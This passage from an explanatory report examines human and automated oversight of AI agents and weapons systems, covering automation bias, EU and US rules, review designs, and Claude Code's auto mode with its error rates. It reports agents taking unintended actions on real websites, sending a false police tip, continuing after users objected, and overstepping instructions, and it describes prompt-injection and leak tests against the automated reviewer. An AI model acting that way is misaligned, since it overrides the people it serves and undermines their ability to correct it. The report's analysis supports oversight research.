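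Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody checks each step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Part of that delay may have come after Anthropic found the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

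Finally, an agent may be better at the task than the person reviewing it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65% of the questions on a difficult science test, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. Bainbridge raised the same problem about computers that weigh more factors than an operator can, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to lower the accuracy of a machine that outperforms them. But a developer asked to approve deleting a folder doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent. The developer needs to know whether anyone still wants the folder, which the agent often doesn't know and the developer often does. Reviewing a finished program depends much more on skill, as the Python results suggest.

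### Approving less and interrupting more

A user who stops approving each step has not necessarily stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's habits change with experience of Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

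On this view, an experienced user who ignores routine steps and intervenes when something looks wrong may supervise better than a novice who clicks "approve" all day. The testers' results make this plausible, because they caught so little when they had to approve every step. Monitoring is also better suited than prompts to catching mistakes where each step looks harmless but the agent is heading in the wrong direction.

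Like the approval rate, however, the interruption rate does not measure how many bad actions people stopped. Some of the increase may also have occurred because users who have turned prompts off must interrupt the agent to correct it, whereas a novice can refuse a prompt. Anthropic notes that some people may have changed a cautious default to suit their preferences, rather than because they had learned to trust the agent.

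Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers interrupt agents mostly to protect the quality of the work. Developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the remaining approval prompts and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

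Interrupting an agent does little to prevent harm from a single command that deletes a database, because the command may finish before anyone has read it. Interrupting also works only if the agent stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 42 cases in which an intervention or a handover to a person failed. In 25 of them, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected.

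## Rules and designs meant to make approval a real check

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some AI systems to give supervisors a stop button or an equivalent. The Act also mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or migrants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that a supervisor can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Providers must also help supervisors stay aware that they may come to rely on the output automatically or too much.

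The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities, although a wrong match by the police can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Nobody can yet tell whether Article 14 will change how supervisors behave. The Act exempts military systems, so Article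 14 would not have applied to the military cases, and ordinary coding agents probably do not count as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making supervisors aware of the bias is enough. The Act gives this duty to the provider, but automation bias also stems from supervisors' working conditions, which their employer controls. Some of the earlier evidence supports this doubt. When Skitka explained over-reliance to students, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events as before. The Israeli officers knew that about one in ten of Lavender's targets was wrong, but still approved them in 20 seconds.

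### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive does not require anyone to control a weapon constantly or approve each shot.

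The directive is more specific about displays, which must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Such a display might have prevented the 2003 launch at the F/A-18, if the officer who ordered the launchers to ready had forgotten that they would fire automatically. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions.

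The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it. It waives this review for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which seems to describe the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. It also excludes software that is not a weapon system. This probably excludes Maven, so the directive would not have governed how commanders approved the target list that included the school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

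The directive's future became uncertain in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement, though the directive remained in place. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could shorten testing or curtail human judgment, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent this. The deadline passed on 3 September, but three weeks later Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as the current rule.

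Congress may define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would codify the phrase and list what it involves. Operators would need a way to intervene, a manual fallback and enough data to monitor the system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could help with the selection problem in the public record because it would include errors that people caught. The House version is less specific, and it was unclear in the summer whether the Senate's wording would survive.

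### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules like these do not protect anyone from an algorithm's mistakes, because people are mostly unable to catch them. Green argues that the rules also create a "false sense of security", which lets agencies adopt bad algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval, before it uses the algorithm.

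In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Patriot shootdowns came close to this. An Army board recommended reprimanding one officer at a command post, although the Army had known for years that the computer misclassified aircraft.

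Defenders of human oversight argue that somebody has to answer for a decision, and a machine can't. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, lists three benefits that scholars claim for human oversight: keeping someone accountable, catching errors, and bringing empathy and context to a decision. The article finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

Accountability might also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. A similar attempt to hold professional pilots accountable had no significant effect.

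The reply seems right about approvers who had the time, evidence and authority to refuse. It is much weaker for a Patriot operator with a minute to decide and no data link. Naming an approver also doesn't rule out holding senior people responsible. In Gaza, an officer approved each target, but commanders had decided that 20 seconds was enough for the approval and had set how many civilians a strike could kill. If only the officer has to answer for the result, the approval has worked as Elish describes.

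### Answering first, waiting or giving a reason

Green's objection would be much weaker if a better design could make people good at catching errors. Researchers have run many experiments on ways to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked. All three designs are forms of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts the habit of quickly accepting what is on the screen.

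Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary displays that explained the AI's answer, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so an employer could not count on it for everyone.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also slows people down. It added 14 seconds per decision for the hurried participants in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles. It may also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed less with the AI, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

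A form could also require the approver to give a reason, but this is only useful if the approver can't answer without looking at the evidence. An Israeli officer would have had to investigate to answer "Who was using this phone?", but could have answered "Why do you approve this target?" with a stock phrase. Even short reasons take time to write. A developer who spent 30 seconds justifying each of 100 approvals a day would lose 50 minutes, and would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

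The evidence for cognitive forcing comes from laboratory and online experiments, mostly lasting under an hour. People may find ways around an annoying step after they have repeated it many times.

### Showing doubt and contrary evidence

An alternative is to give people better grounds for judging the machine. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors fly a simulator in icing conditions with an aid that advised them how to respond. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence at each moment. The second group stalled the aircraft less often and was more likely to reverse a wrong first response.

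A confidence reading helps supervisors only if it is accurate. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing that night, but a faulty system might not have detected its own fault. A confidence figure can also mislead if it ignores the base rate. A Patriot computer might have found that a track matched a missile's flight profile almost perfectly, but if four in five missile labels were false, the crew needed to see that error rate instead.

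A display can present the evidence on both sides and leave out the recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who saw this display were more accurate and relied less on the machine than those who received a recommendation, but they made slightly less use of the machine when it was right. The experiment did not involve a real workplace. Evidence on both sides takes longer to read, and the display depends on the machine to find evidence against its own answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display with a related problem, because it relied on the agent's own judgment of which requirements it had met.

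### Planting errors on purpose

Weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. It then tells the screener whether they caught it. The fake images increase the number of threats screeners see and let managers see which screeners miss them.

The mechanism has some experimental support. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one. Several attempted remedies failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these were rare again. However, people who are more willing to report a target also raise more false alarms, so screeners open more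 passengers' bags.

Airports use planted images in daily work, but Wolfe's evidence comes from the laboratory. Anthropic's planted commands show that a company can test people who supervise AI in the same way. The number of tests matters because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. The planted errors must also resemble real mistakes. A command that wipes a disk tests whether people read the prompt at all, but not whether they would notice a backwards login check.

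A fake threat can be dangerous if people mistake it for a real one. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers, and fighter jets took off. A test in a live system therefore needs a reliable way to cancel the consequences, as Anthropic's test did.

### A second reviewer

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which matters because a second reviewer helps less when both make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors and either can stop an action. If they miss errors independently, only 9% of errors will get past both. If the same misleading evidence fools both, 30% will get past them, and the second reviewer will catch nothing the first missed. In Skitka's research, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

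Adding a second independent reviewer is not enough if both reviewers miss most errors. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so two such testers deciding independently would both approve about 75%.

Skilled reviewers with different weaknesses get better results. Swedish hospitals normally have two radiologists read each breast scan. In *Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared this with using one radiologist and an AI in the routine screening of 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, and one radiologist with the AI found 261. Unlike most of the evidence on checking machines, this result comes from real clinical work. However, the AI was a second reader, and the radiologist's job was not to approve its output.

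### Training on the machine's failures

After 2003, the Army trained Patriot crews on cases like the two shootdowns. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a similar approach in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

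This was a small laboratory study, and the effect may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, the benefit of seeing an agent fail openly seemed to fade after one correct task. Training also has to include the failures that matter. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false missiles, so crews could not practise on them.

### Asking for fewer decisions

The remedies so far add work to each approval, so they are practical only if an organisation asks for fewer approvals. It could ask supervisors to approve a whole plan once, and after that only actions with serious consequences. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than individual approval prompts, though not necessarily because they have spotted a danger.

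Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Prompts for important decisions also have to look different from routine ones.

Designers can also limit what the system can do. A sandbox is a closed-off area of a computer where an agent can work without reaching anything outside, and it works even when nobody is watching. But according to Anthropic, someone must configure each new capability, and giving an agent access to the internet or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Limits also fail when people misunderstand them. Commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby to prevent another shootdown, but that limit ended when an officer ordered one battery to ready.

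Approval matters less when actions are reversible, because someone can repair a mistake later. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and each error takes 100,000 seconds to fix, repairs take an average of 100 seconds per decision. If a backup cuts each repair to 1,000 seconds, the average falls to one second, and a one-minute check is hardly worth doing. Claude Code's auto mode applies this principle by letting the agent edit files inside a project without review, since programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them.

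Sandboxes and backups cannot undo a leaked password or a missile strike. The case for them also rests more on engineering logic than on experiments with supervisors. Researchers have not shown, for instance, that people judge each decision better when they make only a few important ones a day.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent

The most radical design replaces the person with another machine for most decisions. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Auto mode works in stages:

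1. The program allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project.
2. A fast AI filter examines the rest, with instructions to block an action if in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands the decision to the user.

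In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the full process. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping let through | Simulated leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
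| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it lets more dangerous ones through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Most blocks are still likely to be false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the system will block about 40 harmless actions for each dangerous one. These false alarms matter much less than Patriot's did, because the agent usually only has to try again, while a false alarm from Patriot could kill a pilot.

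Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands it had shown its 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In the hypothetical company whose staff see ten dangerous prompts a day, the number approved would drop from eight or nine to about one.

Results from real use agree but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged and found a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

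Outside testers have found more weak points in auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve auto mode, whose miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

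### Who checks the automated reviewer

With an automated reviewer, the user no longer has to judge each action but does have to judge how far to rely on the reviewer. This is also a trust calibration problem, and in some respects a harder one, because the user rarely sees what the reviewer allowed. A developer who gets no prompts for a month cannot tell whether the reviewer missed dangerous actions or there were none to catch.

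Keeping the person as a second check helps less than it might seem to. The published totals for the planted commands let readers compare the testers' decisions with auto mode's.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers would have caught six of those (5%). They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. So the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, probably because some were harder to recognise as dangerous. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

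A careful person might add much more, because auto mode's real mistakes often concern something the user knows. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and could quickly say whether they had. The system would make better use of both the user and the model if it asked the user when consent was in doubt and handled obviously destructive commands itself.

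Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It says auto mode is probably a step backwards for anyone who does check every action carefully. There may not be many such users, and their number may shrink if the default stops giving them practice, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators.

The same problem will arise wherever software checks other software, including the checks the Pentagon added to Maven after Minab. Testers can measure an automated reviewer's miss rate by planting dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with people, but they would have to repeat the test after every update to the agent or the reviewer because the rate can change. Anthropic makes both the agent and its reviewer, and most of the published error rates come from Anthropic. A company that relies on auto mode could plant errors in its own work and have someone recheck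 a random sample of the actions auto mode allowed.
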